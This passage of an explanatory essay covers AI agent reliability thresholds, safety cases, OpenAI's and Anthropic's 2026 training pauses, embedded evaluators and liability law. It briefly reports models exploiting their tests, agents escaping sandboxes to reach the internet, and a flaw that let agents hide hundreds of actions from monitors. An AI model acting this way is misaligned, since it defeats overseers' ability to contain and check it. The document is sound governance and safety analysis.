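The reliability threshold can be lower when a person checks the agent's work, but how much lower depends on how much she catches. Suppose a company will accept one uncaught harmful action in 10,000. An agent working alone may attempt no more than that. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of harmful actions, the agent can attempt 1/(1 − *c*) times as many for the same result. The limit can be ten times as loose if she catches 90%, but only about 1.16 times as loose if she catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers. A rule that relaxed the requirements whenever a person was involved would therefore be much too generous.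 The company should measure what its reviewers catch before relaxing the requirements.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could game the scores, or treat a good score as sufficient reason to release an agent too early.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case can include evidence that doesn't reduce to a score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context. That suits deployment in a medical practice better than a training run, which has no patients, users or particular purpose. In a safety case for training, the developer has to argue that the model won't escape, do damage or learn dangerous habits during the run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for decisions about development as well as deployment.

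On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover three areas:

- Alignment training: developers remove tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit their tests.
- Containment: testers attack the isolated environments in which models train, and every service a model could reach.
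- Monitoring: software watches the agents and can pause a run automatically, and the agents can't alter the records of what they did.

Alignment training tries to change the model's behaviour, while the other two approaches assume it will sometimes misbehave. The guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were still a goal in September.

By 18 November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The process doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to accept a safety case.

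### The pauses of 2026

A safety review means little unless a company will stop when the answer is no. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training.

| Start | What the company delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| September | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
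| November | Anthropic: the first stage of training for its next leading model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's pauses followed the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI is also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the flagged activity.

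The September pause also revealed security problems. OpenAI set agents to attack its own defences, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that the agents had escaped their environments and reached the live internet. In a separate pilot review, METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the repairs.

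Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the company to delay its Claude update. He would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

In each case, the company decides when to stop and when to start again. Competitors can carry on in the meantime, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep its pauses short. OpenAI and Anthropic now both argue for common rules, though they want different ones.

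*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and tying progress in capabilities to progress in safety. The assessments would cover internal training and use, which could close the gap left by rules that focus on released models. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic plans to try a shorter wait of 14 days.

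OpenAI's proposal, published on the same day, is less specific about the law. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed agreed levels of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing between eight equally likely options.

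Perplexity alone is a poor basis for regulation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and a low perplexity doesn't indicate whether a model will do what people ask. OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

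OpenAI does not say how to enforce the limits or what governments would do. In September, it had described its proposed international standards as a technical basis for national decisions, not a system of licensing or approval before release (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*, 2026).

Neither proposal was law at the start of December 2026. President Trump had warned that strict rules could slow American progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes their bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Someone who thinks a sufficiently capable system can never be made safe should probably prefer the ban, since a waiting period assumes that developers will learn enough in that time to make the system safe.

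### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who tests only the finished model can't judge most of these promises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every place a model runs. *Embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company, can examine both the model and how the company manages it.

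Anthropic and OpenAI both began such programmes in autumn 2026, on quite different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Limited to agreed areas, with restrictions on talking to staff |
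| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | Apollo publishes reports and can explain the limits on its work |

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR and two other organisations. Researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before the two can have a substantive conversation. That could discourage an employee who knows about a missed warning from contacting the team. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

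Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers its partners credible, but thinks it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. This seems fair. Anthropic's terms are better, but only METR gets the fullest access. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

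Both companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Public companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law requires an audit and sets standards for it. Amodei's outline would require embedded evaluators by law. OpenAI has linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary.

### Who pays when things go wrong

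If the medical practice's agent tells a patient with a heart attack to rest at home, the loss could fall on the patient, the practice or the developer. Whoever is made to bear it has a reason to prevent the next mistake.

Making users bear the loss encourages them to check the advice. But a patient usually knows less than anyone else involved and can't change the agent. It makes more sense to hold users responsible for deliberate misuse, though a fraudster may be hard to find and unable to repay victims.

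In a 2024 case that Rabanser and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Holding deployers liable for such errors gives them a reason to limit what their agents may do.

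However, the deployer may not be able to fix the cause. For example, 1,000 practices might use the same agent, whose mistakes cost each practice's patients £100,000 a year. Each practice could halve that by paying a nurse £20,000 to check the advice, or £20 million in total. The developer could achieve the same reduction by spending £1 million on the model. If only the practices are liable, the developer has no direct reason to do so, although it might lose customers to a safer rival.

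The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more of the cost on developers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one that seems likely. The directive covers injuries, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of data used for work, so it wouldn't have helped Lemkin.

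In most cases, a developer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Real unpredictability could therefore become a legal defence. Research on predicting failures would weaken that defence, because a court could ask why the developer hadn't used the available methods. That question is close to the "any diligent method" test that Zhou and colleagues propose.

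A law can set safety rules without shielding the companies that follow them from lawsuits. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under Amodei's outline, companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm under existing law, and states could set stricter rules than the federal government. This is sensible because regulators can't foresee every failure.

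Liability is least effective at preventing the worst outcomes. A company worth £1 billion can't pay for a £100 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large losses, but an insurer would need a way to estimate the risk.

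American courts may soon have to consider some of these questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case depends on negligence, the court will have to decide how much of this OpenAI should have foreseen.
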